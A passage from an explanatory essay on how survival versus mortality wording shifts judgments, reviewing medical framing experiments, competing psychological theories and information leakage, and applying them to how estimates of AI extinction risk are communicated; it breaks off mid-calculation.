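The results are standardized mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. In the table, which covers only attribute framing, a positive number means positive wording produced the higher score.

| Outcome | Studies | Standardized difference | 95 percent interval |
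|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1 | −0.58 | −0.94 to −0.22 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 2 | 0.36 | −0.13 to 0.85 |
| Persuasiveness | 11 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.37 |
| Behavior | 1 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.31 |

The average effect on persuasiveness is close to zero, which could mean that framing had no effect in any study or that opposite effects cancelled out. Under the rule about deaths, survival wording should make a risky operation more attractive and a life-saving drug less attractive, so averaging the two would show little effect. The 2003 figure of 1.51 avoids this problem because it concerns only surgery. The Cochrane reviewers found large differences between studies that they could not explain, and they thought framing might work under conditions not yet identified. The type of treatment may be one of those conditions, but confirming this would require sorting their 11 studies by treatment.

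The result for behavior is even less relevant to the surgeon's choice of words than it seems, because 16 of the studies that measured behavior tested goal framing and only one tested attribute framing. According to Medical Xpress, the review's studies covered decisions such as whether to use sunscreen or condoms, take medicine for high blood pressure, exercise regularly or attend a screening test. A person persuaded to exercise still has to do it every week, and many things can get in the way. Elie Akl, the lead author, similarly said that framing might change what patients think of a screening test or whether they intend to have it without changing what they eventually do.

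Choosing between surgery and radiation differs from using sunscreen because the patient decides once, in a doctor's office, perhaps soon after hearing the figures. We can therefore infer little about that decision from weak effects on sunscreen use. A strong effect on an imagined operation is also little evidence that patients behave the same way when the operation is real, and the reviewers were right to keep opinions and behavior separate.

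### Imagined patients and real ones

Tang and Chooi found a consistent framing effect among people without cancer but not enough evidence of a robust one among people who had it. This may be because patients pay more attention to the facts, talk to more people or already have strong preferences, or only because researchers have studied too few of them. There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect in a clinic, since a healthy student can tick "surgery" on a questionnaire in seconds and face no consequences, but the review does not establish one.

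*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (2020) found three studies that compared survival and mortality wording and measured treatment choice, and rated all three as low quality. It concluded that framing affects choices, but drew no conclusion about the direction because the treatments were too different to compare. It also included one high-quality experiment on limb surgery, in which more people chose amputation when they read a negative description of saving the limb. But the negative description compared the saved limb with a healthy person's, while the positive one compared it with an amputee's. The two descriptions gave different facts, so the result is not evidence about equivalent frames.

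*Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world* (1989) examined decisions in the clinic about additional treatment for breast cancer and concluded that framing had less influence there than in experiments. Doctors presented the information in conversation, and other factors mattered more to the decision. The doctors also tended to use the same frame for every patient, however severe the disease. This limits the conclusion, since a study can't easily detect the effect of a difference in wording that rarely occurs.

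The best recent evidence from people with relevant experience comes from a German study, *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents* (Forth, Hammerle and colleagues, 2024). In it, 220 parents whose own children had been born very preterm, on average about six years earlier, watched videos of a doctor telling the parents of an imaginary infant that the child had a serious brain hemorrhage. In one version, the doctor gave a 50 percent chance of survival and, if the child lived, a 50 percent chance of no impairment. In the other, the doctor gave a 50 percent risk of death and a 50 percent risk of impairment among survivors. Parents judged the child's prospects after watching their first video.

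Parents who heard about survival were more optimistic that the infant would live, averaging 4.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64 for those who heard about death. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, larger than the 0.36 that Cochrane reported for perceived effectiveness. Parents who heard about survival were also more likely to remember the survival figure correctly. After seeing both videos, 89 percent preferred the optimistic one.

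This trial is especially informative because both versions used the same number, 50 percent. Neither ratios nor a tendency to react to large or small numbers can explain the result. The parents must have responded to something else about the message, though not necessarily to the words, because the actor playing the doctor also changed facial expression and body language to suit each version. A doctor who looks hopeful may raise parents' hopes whatever the percentage. The trial is good evidence that the overall manner of delivering a prognosis matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the words "survive" and "die" from the effect of the doctor's demeanor.

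A reasonable estimate is that the frame changes the opinion of around 15 to 20 people in every 100 when the medical choice is imagined, whether they are doctors or patients. The Geneva surveys found a difference of 15 to 17 percentage points, and the small American survey found 18. People in Geneva saw only one percentage for each drug, so they had no series of deaths to add up by mistake. Some experiments with surgery suggest a larger effect, but misreading may account for part of it. There isn't enough evidence to give a comparable figure for patients making a real decision. The effect is probably smaller for them, judging by the 2003 review and the breast cancer study, but measuring how much smaller would require a trial that varied only the wording and then recorded what patients chose.

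## Why do equivalent statements produce different judgments?

Psychologists have several explanations for why survival and mortality frames lead people, even doctors, to different judgments. Prospect theory attributes the effect to how people value gains and losses, the association account to the thoughts a word brings to mind, query theory to the order in which people think of reasons, and fuzzy-trace theory to the simple meaning people take from a number. All four predict that "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" will sound worse than "a 90 percent chance of survival". They differ on what should make the gap larger or smaller, so experiments can help distinguish them.

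### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In the theory, a person first settles on a reference point, then gives each gain or loss a value, multiplies it by a weight that depends on its probability, and adds up the results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave formulas for the values and weights, but said that no formal theory existed of how people settle on the reference point. The formulas therefore apply only after the wording has led someone to a reference point.

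The value of an outcome is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is known as loss aversion.

Suppose that these formulas apply to lives, and that an operation on 100 patients leaves 90 alive. In the survival frame, the reference point is that everyone dies, and the result falls short of a perfect one by

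100^0.88 − 90^0.88 ≈ 57.5 − 52.4 = 5.1

In the mortality frame, the reference point is that everyone lives, and the same ten deaths cost

2.25 × 10^0.88 ≈ 17.1

The deaths count for more than three times as much in the mortality frame, partly because they come right after the reference point, where each unit matters most. That alone would raise their impact from 5.1 to 7.6, and loss aversion accounts for the rest of the increase. The calculation quantifies the explanation that McNeil's team gave for the lung cancer results.

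A single event needs the weighting function as well, because there is only one outcome and the number is its probability. The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People who follow this formula give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A 90 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.71, and a 10 percent chance of a loss gets about 0.17.

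The formula predicts a smaller framing effect for a catastrophe than for the 100 patients. Let V be the value of survival. In the survival frame, a 90 percent chance of survival is worth 0.71V, which is 0.29V less than certain survival. In the mortality frame, a 10 percent chance of losing everything counts as a loss of 0.17 × 2.25V, or 0.38V. The mortality frame is worse by about a third, compared with more than threefold for the patients. Without loss aversion, the survival frame would be worse, because the formula shrinks 90 percent by more than it inflates 10 percent. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of over 600 estimates that puts average loss aversion at 1.955 instead of 2.25. With that figure, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.33V in the mortality frame and 0.29V in the survival frame.

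Listeners may be reporting a good feeling in the survival frame and a bad feeling in the mortality frame, which would predict a large gap between their judgments. Prospect theory doesn't confirm or rule out this explanation, because it describes choices between gambles, not ratings of one statement.

These numbers are only illustrations. The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students who chose between sure amounts and gambles, all for hypothetical sums of up to $400. People's feelings about their own death or human extinction may follow a quite different curve. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether, so the formula is unreliable for someone whose p(doom) is 0.01 percent.

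The theory predicted choices about money well. It predicts that people will gamble on a small chance of a gain or to escape a likely loss, but play safe when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and 22 of the 25 students showed this whole pattern. The theory explains the effect of wording less well. It implies that the usual result in the 600-person disease problem should reverse when the gamble's probabilities are low, but Kühberger reports that a 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal. He also points out that a label on ground beef involves no risk, so the theory cannot explain why "75% lean" sounds better than "25% fat".

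In another experiment that Kühberger describes, people rated the options in a risky choice one at a time. The frame changed their ratings of the sure option but had little effect on those of the gamble. Prospect theory doesn't explain this difference, because it predicts that the frame should turn both options from gains into losses. Kühberger suggests that risky-choice framing may be a special case of attribute framing. If he is right, the surgeon's 90 percent and the beef label are closer to the basic phenomenon than the disease problem is.

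### Associations with a word

The usual explanation for attribute framing is simpler and doesn't require the listener to have a reference point. Hearing "survive" or "die" brings pleasant or unpleasant thoughts to mind, and those thoughts influence the judgment. On this account, the probability matters less than the word next to it, because "catastrophe" makes people think of disasters and "survival" makes them think of safety.

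Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people had more favorable associations with buying ground beef when its label gave the percentage of lean meat instead of the percentage of fat. He suggested that the label affects people's judgments by changing these associations. The finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may judge the beef favorably first and form the favorable associations afterward.

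A better test is to give people another source of thoughts about what they are judging. If a label works by bringing certain thoughts to mind, this should weaken its effect. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, a 1988 experiment, people rated beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than beef labeled "25% fat", but the difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. This may also be why, in Woodhead's thesis, older adults with some experience of cancer were less likely to show a framing effect. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a similar reduction when people judge its probability, although long familiarity with arguments about AI might also weaken the effect.

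There is some evidence that words have this effect in risky choices too. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* (Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which Wallin's team could predict people's choices from how pleasant the wording of each option seemed.

Automatic reactions to positive or negative words probably don't fully explain the difference. Schneider, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Incidental Framing Effects and Associative Processes*, studied attribute frames in broadcast news stories and concluded that listeners react automatically to these words but also draw inferences about the wider situation. The dissertation *Double Attribute Frames* reports a series of experiments in which people judged statements with both labels, such as "85% lean, 15% fat", in a stable way that the association account had not predicted. One would expect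 such statements to bring both positive and negative thoughts to mind, and so to be judged somewhere between the two single-label versions.

The account also concerns opinions, which may not lead to action. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 food studies in which the frame had a large effect on attitudes (a standardized difference of 0.82) and almost none on intentions (0.05). Saying "10 percent chance of catastrophe" might therefore make AI seem more frightening without changing what the audience plans to do about it.

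### Query theory

Query theory starts from the fact that recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall another. A person facing a decision asks, in effect, "Why should I choose this?" and then "Why should I choose the other?" They think of more answers to the first question because those answers make later ones harder to recall. A frame can therefore change a decision by changing which question comes first.

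Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, using a version of the disease problem in which 720 people were at risk. In one experiment, 170 people typed their thoughts one by one before choosing, and afterward marked which program each thought supported. Those who read about lives saved listed an average of 1.18 more thoughts for the certain program than for the gamble, compared with 0.41 more for those who read about deaths. The lives-saved group also tended to list thoughts favoring the certain program earlier, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

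Such lists can't show whether the thoughts caused the choice, so Wall and colleagues told 534 other people which program to argue for first. Some began with the program that their frame favors, meaning the certain program for lives saved and the gamble for deaths. Their odds of choosing the certain program were about 5.8 times as high with the "saved" wording as with the "die" wording. Among people who began with the other program, the ratio was only about 2. Everyone wrote reasons for both programs, so the difference came from the order and not from extra thought.

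The result holds across many studies. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) combined 27 papers on several kinds of decision. They found that frames change the order of people's reasons (d = 0.34, where d is the difference in standard deviations), and that the order and content of those reasons account for part of the frame's effect on choice. Changing the order reduced that effect from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39.

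The order of reasons may not explain more than half of an ordinary framing effect. In the first experiment by Wall and colleagues, where nobody told people what to think about first, the odds ratio was only about 2, the same as in the group that later argued against its frame. When they repeated both experiments with a more vivid story about children with Ebola, the ratio was about 3.5 without instructions, 5.2 in the favorable order and 1.8 in the unfavorable one. Telling people to start with the side that the frame favors seems to enlarge the effect. If many of the people included in the 0.92 estimate had such instructions, it overstates the effect when people think freely. Kühberger's estimate for the standard disease problem, about 0.6, lies between the two figures.

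Some of the effect remained even in the unfavorable order, so the frame must also work in another way or still have some influence on people's thoughts despite the instruction.

Query theory requires something that determines which reasons people consider first, and Wall and colleagues propose that it is the emotional tone of the wording. They suggest that "saved" sounds good, so people start by looking for reasons to choose the option that promises it. The association account and query theory are therefore compatible, since a word could bring certain thoughts to mind, which could then crowd out others. The feelings that participants reported on a questionnaire did not predict their choices. The tone of what they wrote about each option did, but it did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the order and number of the arguments.

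For AI, the theory predicts that someone who hears "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" will first think of ways things could go wrong and then have trouble thinking of safeguards. Someone who hears "a 90 percent chance of survival" will do the reverse. Asking each to think of the opposite reasons first should bring their judgments closer together. The size of the effect should depend on the listener. Wall and colleagues mention an earlier study in which calling a carbon fee a "tax" or an "offset" changed the order of Republicans' thoughts but not Democrats'. The word "extinction" might likewise make little difference to someone who already thinks about AI risk every day.

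### Fuzzy-trace theory

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people remember exact numbers but mostly decide on the gist, the basic meaning of the information. They start with the simplest gist and make finer distinctions only if it doesn't separate the options. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", while the gamble becomes "some will be saved or none will". Saving some is better than saving none, so people favor the certain program. When the wording is about deaths, the choice is between "some will die" and "some will die or none will", so people favor the gamble, which offers a chance that none will die.

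In fuzzy-trace theory, the framing effect depends on the word "none", which makes the theory easy to test. The gamble always has a zero outcome, in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. In prospect theory, that outcome has a value of zero, so deleting it from the text should not change anyone's choice. In fuzzy-trace theory, the deletion leaves "some saved" in both options, so the framing effect should disappear. If a researcher keeps the zero outcome and deletes the other half of the gamble, only the contrast between some and none remains, and the effect should grow.

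In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested these and other versions with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

| How the text described the options | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 23.8 percent | 47.5 percent | 23.7 points |
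| Gamble without its zero outcome | 36.7 percent | 29.6 percent | −7.1 points |
| Gamble with only its zero outcome | 11.3 percent | 82.3 percent | 71.0 points |
| Both options in full | 25.0 percent | 34.9 percent | 9.9 points |

Deleting the zero outcome removed the usual framing effect, and presenting only the zero outcome tripled it. These results are hard to reconcile with prospect theory, though the theory can be partly defended because it does not specify what readers assume about the missing outcome. Someone who reads only of "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" has to guess what happens in the remaining 1/3 of cases.

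The last row is a problem for fuzzy-trace theory. "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved" states both the good and the bad outcome of the certain option, as the description of the gamble does, so the simple contrasts should cancel out. Earlier studies, most of them small, had found no framing effect in this case. DeKay tested it with 477 people and found an effect of about 10 points. None of the three versions of fuzzy-trace theory in the study predicts this effect.

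The rival explicated valence account fits the results at least as well. On this view, readers prefer an option with only good news to one with mixed news, and mixed news to bad. The version that performed best also assumes that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", and it can explain the remaining 10 points. The zero-outcome test is therefore strong evidence that people respond to what the text mentions, but weaker evidence that they reduce it to "some" and "none".

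A statement with one number gives the listener no second option to compare, so the theory's prediction depends on which gist the listener forms. "Ten percent die" may become "some die", and "90 percent survive" may become "most live", which sounds much better. But *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, which applies the theory to flu vaccines, explains that a gist can also be a rough ranking, such as a low or high risk. If "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" becomes "the risk is low" and "a 90 percent chance of survival" becomes "survival is likely", the two gists are almost the same. The frame should matter most to people who interpret the chance of catastrophe as "it could happen". For them, 5 percent and 10 percent would be much the same, but a probability small enough to count as "essentially none" would fall into a different category.

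### Which account fits a single number?

For a catastrophe that happens once or not at all, the accounts disagree most clearly about the role of the number.

| Account | When the frame should matter more or less |
|---|---|
| Prospect theory | More as the bad outcome becomes likelier, if people compare each statement with certain survival |
| Association | About equally at any probability, but less for people with other sources of information |
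| Query theory | Less if people first think of reasons on the other side |
| Fuzzy-trace theory | More when the two numbers lead to a different gist, such as "could happen" and "will probably be fine" |

By the same calculation as before, prospect theory predicts that the mortality frame makes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe seem worse by about 0.09V, and a 50 percent chance by about 0.44V.

In an experiment reported in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people read about attempts to replicate research findings, described in either positive or negative terms, and then chose between two drugs. The table shows how many chose the drug that the positive wording favored.

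| Share of attempts that succeeded | Positive wording | Negative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 62 percent | 54 percent | 8 points |
| 43 percent | 80 percent | 43 percent | 37 points |
| 81 percent | 90 percent | 49 percent | 41 points |
| 92 percent | 93 percent | 42 percent | 51 points |

The bottom row, which is closest to "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die", has the largest effect. The top row, where failure is very likely, has the smallest effect, which is not statistically significant. The prospect theory calculation predicts the opposite pattern.

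In the negative column, people were no keener on the drug when 8 percent of attempts had failed than when 92 percent had. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a modest preference in the expected direction, but it is unlikely to have missed a strong one. People seem to have reacted to the idea of failure regardless of its amount, much as the association account would suggest. That account has more trouble explaining the positive column, where the number clearly did matter. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain why "most succeeded" is more attractive than "few succeeded", but by the same reasoning "most failed" should have put people off more than "few failed" did.

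Prospect theory explains comparisons between two numbers better than the unpleasant associations of the word "die" do. In the Geneva study, "die" applied to both drugs, so its associations give no obvious reason to prefer the new one. Under prospect theory's value function, the difference between 4 and 6 deaths is about 3.3 units and the difference between 94 and 96 survivors is about 1.0, so the new drug's advantage should seem larger in the mortality frame, as it did.

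No single account explains every result, and people may not all reason alike. Kühberger describes a 2023 study that compared formal versions of four models of risky choice and found that most people's decisions fitted a mixture of them. For a statement with one number, the evidence favors a reaction to the words over prospect theory's value and weighting functions. Association has the most direct support. Query theory plausibly explains how a first reaction develops into a judgment, though the best evidence for it comes from choices between options. The experiments with single numbers also don't rule out information leakage, since a listener who hears "10 percent failed" may wonder why the speaker chose to mention failure.

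## Is it a mistake to respond to the frame?

A listener who wonders why a speaker mentioned failure instead of success is treating the choice of words as evidence, and it may be good evidence. This complicates the usual view that people make a mistake when they respond differently to equivalent statements. The argument for that view has three premises:

- The two statements give the listener the same relevant information.
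- Given that information and the listener's own aims, one option is better than the other.
- The listener would choose one option after hearing one statement and the other option after hearing its equivalent.

If all three are true, one of the two choices must go against the listener's aims. Suppose a patient would accept an operation on hearing that 90 percent survive but refuse it on hearing that 10 percent die. The refusal is a mistake if the operation is right for this patient, and otherwise the acceptance is a mistake. A researcher can therefore detect a mistake without knowing what the patient values.

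The experiments with random groups support the third premise, at least for many people. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that the other two are often false.

### What speakers reveal by choosing a frame

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter test than logical equivalence, because a speaker's choice of frame can itself convey information. Under their test, a rational listener must respond the same way to two frames only if the frames are "information equivalent", meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

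The argument is a simple use of probability. Let C be a background fact, such as that a treatment has more deaths than its alternatives. If speakers use the mortality frame more often when C is true, then

P("10 percent die" | C) > P("10 percent die" | not C)

and by Bayes' theorem, a listener who hears "10 percent die" should think C more likely than one who hears "90 percent survive".

Sher and McKenzie suggested that speakers tend to mention whichever quality is more common than they expected. To test this, they asked people to roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of people whose die had one black side described the result by how many times black came up, compared with 36 percent of people whose die had five.

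These figures show how much a listener could learn. Someone who thinks the two kinds of dice are equally likely and hears "black three out of six times" should raise the probability that the die has a single black side from 50 percent to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent. If the speaker mentions white instead, the probability should fall to about 21 percent.

Listeners do seem to pick up such clues. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty one and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Both cups now held the same amount, but people chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Their answers to later questions suggested that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

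McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people were more likely to infer that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that a new one had 50 percent survival rather than 50 percent mortality. This could help explain why the German parents of preterm children reacted differently to two prognoses that both used the number 50. A parent who hears about a 50 percent chance of survival may assume that such infants usually do worse.

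A frame can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie had people read that a research team was either brilliant or incompetent, then describe it to a supervisor. Both teams had the same success rate, but people were more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes and the incompetent one by its failures. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation, and a patient might reasonably hear one when a surgeon says "90 percent survive".

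### What "a 10 percent chance of extinction" reveals

Someone who hears a speaker warn of "a 10 percent chance of extinction" may infer that the speaker finds 10 percent high. The strength of that inference should depend on how often other speakers would have used the same words. Most people take human survival for granted, so almost any noticeable chance of extinction is higher than they would expect. Alarmed and relaxed speakers may both mention extinction, and if they do, a listener can learn little from the word about how alarmed a speaker is.

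A listener might learn more from the survival frame because it is less common. McKenzie and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry with a glass of water. Speakers normally say how full the glass is, so "half empty" is a stronger clue than "half full" to what it held before. Suppose that 95 percent of speakers who find the risk alarming would mention extinction rather than survival, and so would 85 percent of those who don't. A listener who starts out undecided should then put the probability that the speaker is alarmed at 53 percent after hearing "10 percent chance of extinction", but at only 25 percent after hearing "90 percent chance of survival". The speaker may have chosen the survival wording because colleagues have much higher estimates of the risk, or to reassure people. These percentages are invented, but wording does seem to follow belief among climate communicators.

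The information a listener takes from the frame must also be relevant to the judgment. If "10 percent die" suggests that other treatments are safer, a patient has a reason to refuse this one. "10 percent chance of extinction" may suggest that the speaker had expected a lower figure, but that doesn't make the 10 percent chance any worse. It may give the listener a reason to ask why the estimate is high, or to think that the speaker wants something done about it.

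### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel raised a different objection to the first premise in 2014. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are equivalent only if both numbers are exact. If readers take them to mean "at least 200" and "at least 400", the certain program really does sound better in the survival frame, because that wording allows for more than 200 survivors while the mortality frame allows for more than 400 deaths.

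In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo applies this idea to the surgeon's figures. "At least 90 of 100 survive" allows 0 to 10 deaths, while "at least 10 die" allows 10 to 100. A reader who considered every number in the range equally likely would expect 5 deaths in the survival frame and 55 in the mortality frame. Yeo treats this as only one possibility, because readers may consider numbers close to the stated one much more likely.

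In one of Mandel's experiments, 64 percent of the 147 participants said they had read the numbers in the incomplete descriptions as "at least" and 30 percent as exact. The usual framing effect appeared in the first group but not in the second. However, Mandel asked about their reading after they had made a choice, and Yeo notes the objection that they may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible.

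In the other test, Mandel added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent chose the certain program in the survival frame and 26 percent in the mortality frame, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent, a gap of 16 points. But each group had only about 38 people, so the margin of error on the smaller gap is about 22 points. The data are therefore consistent with both no remaining effect and no reduction in the effect.

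In *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated Mandel's experiment with about 98 people in each group. They found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly" (p < .001). They also failed to replicate Mandel's result on the measure he had given more weight, how strongly people preferred each program. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose the certain program in the survival frame and 25 percent in the mortality frame. Mandel welcomed the replication in a short response below the post and answered at greater length on his own website.

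The "at least" reading is probably not the main cause of the effect in the disease problem. The original text already includes the phrase "exact scientific estimate", and McKenzie and colleagues add that this reading is implausible for gambles over money, which produce the same pattern of choices. It could still contribute, since the full descriptions in DeKay's experiment, which rule out "at least", shrank the effect without removing it. The added detail could also have shrunk the effect in other ways.

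Some philosophers and linguists question the equivalence without relying on a misreading. McKenzie and colleagues report the linguist Bart Geurts's argument that the two clauses cannot have the same meaning, because "It's good that 200 people will be saved" makes sense while "It's good that 400 people will die" sounds monstrous. In *Meaning and framing*, Fisher (2020) uses attribute framing to examine the boundary between what a sentence means and what listeners infer from its use. Whether the extra information is part of the meaning or inferred matters little for the question of rationality, because a difference in meaning excuses a different choice only if it gives the listener information relevant to that choice.

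### How much can information leakage justify?

Even if a frame is informative, the listener may react to it too strongly. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tried to separate the inference from the wording. They asked one group of students to rate a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" estimated 42 percent, and those who read "missed" estimated 49 percent.

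A third group read both of the player's figures, made and missed, plus one estimate of typical performance from the second group. These students saw no one-sided frame, but they rated the player 5.50 on average if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inference alone therefore produced a gap of 1.04 points, about two-thirds of the 1.51 points that the frames produced. The difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant, so inference might explain the whole effect or much less of it.

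This makes inference a plausible cause of the effect, but doesn't show that the effect is the right size. To show that, we would need to know how much typical performance differs between occasions when speakers say "made" and when they say "missed". The dice experiment gives that kind of information for dice, but not for basketball players or operations.

In a second experiment with 364 people, those who knew more about professional basketball were less affected by the frame. The predicted gap was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz and 0.56 for people who got every question right. Basketball knowledge did not change how people rated a treatment described by survival or death. Leong and colleagues argue that people who know what is typical have less to learn from the frame. But the association account might also predict this, since tasting the beef weakened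 the effect of its label. The pattern also held only for women; the men showed no framing effect in the basketball question at any level of knowledge.

A listener who knows that a coin toss decided the wording can learn nothing from it, so information leakage cannot justify any reaction to the frame. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments assign frames at random, but participants usually don't know this and may be applying a habit that works well elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion in which two drawn tabletops have the same dimensions but one looks longer, because the eye uses depth cues that are reliable for real tables.

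If people respond to a frame only because they draw sensible inferences from the speaker's choice of it, the effect should shrink when they learn that the speaker had little choice. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people, reported in *From preference shifts to information leaks*. Reducing the speaker's apparent freedom to choose a frame weakened the effect only occasionally, mostly when the same person saw both frames. These results don't fit well with the view that such inferences explain the whole effect. Any effect that remains when the speaker clearly had no choice needs another explanation, such as the associations of the words, and a different argument that responding to the frame is reasonable.

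Sher and McKenzie asked some people to persuade a listener to choose the certain program in the disease problem, and others to argue for the gamble. Those arguing for the certain program were more likely to describe the programs by lives saved. Among people given no such instructions, 81 percent of those who preferred the certain program described it by lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie consider these results preliminary, and say it is still unclear whether leakage, in which a speaker's choice of frame reveals information to the listener, matters much in risky-choice framing.

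A persuader's frame is evidence of what the persuader wants. If a campaigner would say "extinction" whether the estimate was higher or lower than expected, the two probabilities in the inequality above are equal, and the listener learns nothing from the word about how the risk compares. A patient may sensibly take a trusted doctor's frame as advice, while a customer should be warier of a salesperson's. People do seem to adjust, since Ghasemi and colleagues found that the framing effect consistently shrank when speaker and listener were competing instead of cooperating. But listeners need to know the speaker's aims to adjust correctly, and someone who mistakes an advocate for a neutral expert may reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Whether an advocate may use a frame this way is an ethical question.

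### What if neither option is better?

The second premise, that one option is better for the listener, can also fail. A person might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without an exact price in mind. If they buy it for $15 one day and turn it down at that price another day, neither decision goes against their values. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many choices are like this, and that people often hold values that conflict. The disease problem is an especially easy case, because all its programs have the same expected number of survivors. Someone who cares only about that number can choose either program in either frame.

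The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can see the killing of his daughter both as obedience to a goddess and as murder. Kühberger doubts that this defense extends to a project described as having a 70 percent chance of success or a 30 percent chance of failure. He seems right, because obedience is a reason for the killing and murder is a reason against it, while the two percentages don't obviously involve different values.

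Imprecise values are also a weaker defense when someone makes several choices. Imagine a government that hears about AI risk in terms of survival and accepts a plan that raises the chance of extinction from 8 to 10 percent in return for $10 billion. It then hears about the risk in terms of extinction and pays $20 billion for a safety measure that lowers the chance from 10 to 8 percent. Each decision might be defensible by itself, but together they leave the government with the original risk and $10 billion less. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can together produce a worse result, as they did in an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, but doubt that this often happens outside the laboratory.

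One could instead ask people who show the effect whether they regret it. Kahneman and Tversky believed they do, and wrote that such people "wish to obey invariance", but reported no figures. In one experiment in a 1993 study by Frisch, 69 percent of those who answered the disease problem inconsistently agreed that the two versions should get the same answer, but in another experiment only 47 percent did. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago found that framing effects appear even when people see both versions with nothing in between to hide the connection.

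More recently, McKenzie and colleagues asked people about a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80 percent of patients or that 20 percent remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording, and reading arguments for or against this view made no significant difference. In a similar experiment with beef labels, 45 percent of people rated the same beef differently under the two labels, and only 15 percent of participants changed any rating when they saw the labels side by side. People may have been defending the ratings they had already given, but that can't explain the opinions about the doctor, because there they had no earlier answer to defend.

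### Why no frame is neutral

The evidence suggests that responding to a frame is reasonable to the extent that the frame reveals something relevant. It is a mistake when the frame reveals nothing relevant and the listener's values are enough to settle the choice. Communicators therefore can't treat either "90 percent survive" or "10 percent die" as neutral. Both wordings lead listeners to guess what the speaker expected or wants, and they may guess wrong even though the number is right.

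A dual frame might not be neutral either. In the basketball experiment, students who read both "made" and "missed" rated the player about 0.8 points higher on average than those who read only one. They had also read an estimate of typical performance, so the cause is uncertain, but Leong and colleagues mention earlier research in which dual frames led to relatively favorable judgments. A speaker can still state the comparison that listeners would otherwise have to infer, as in "A 10 percent chance of extinction, up from the 5 percent I would have given last year."

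## Does the effect carry over from a patient's risk to a shared catastrophe?

Most of the medical experiments concern a risk that a patient might accept for better health. A catastrophe that threatens everyone differs in several ways. Some of these differences should weaken the framing effect, and others could strengthen or even reverse it. The closest experiments are about imagined disasters or climate change, and most of them compare statements that aren't strictly equivalent.

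### A rate and a single event

"Ten percent of patients die" is a rate, so a surgeon who operates on 100 such patients should expect about 10 deaths and 90 survivors. "There is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies" describes a single event that will either kill everyone or not happen, so the 10 percent and the remaining 90 percent are the chances of those two outcomes, not shares of a group of people.

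For a population of 8 billion, the two statements imply the same average number of deaths:

10 percent of people die: 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million

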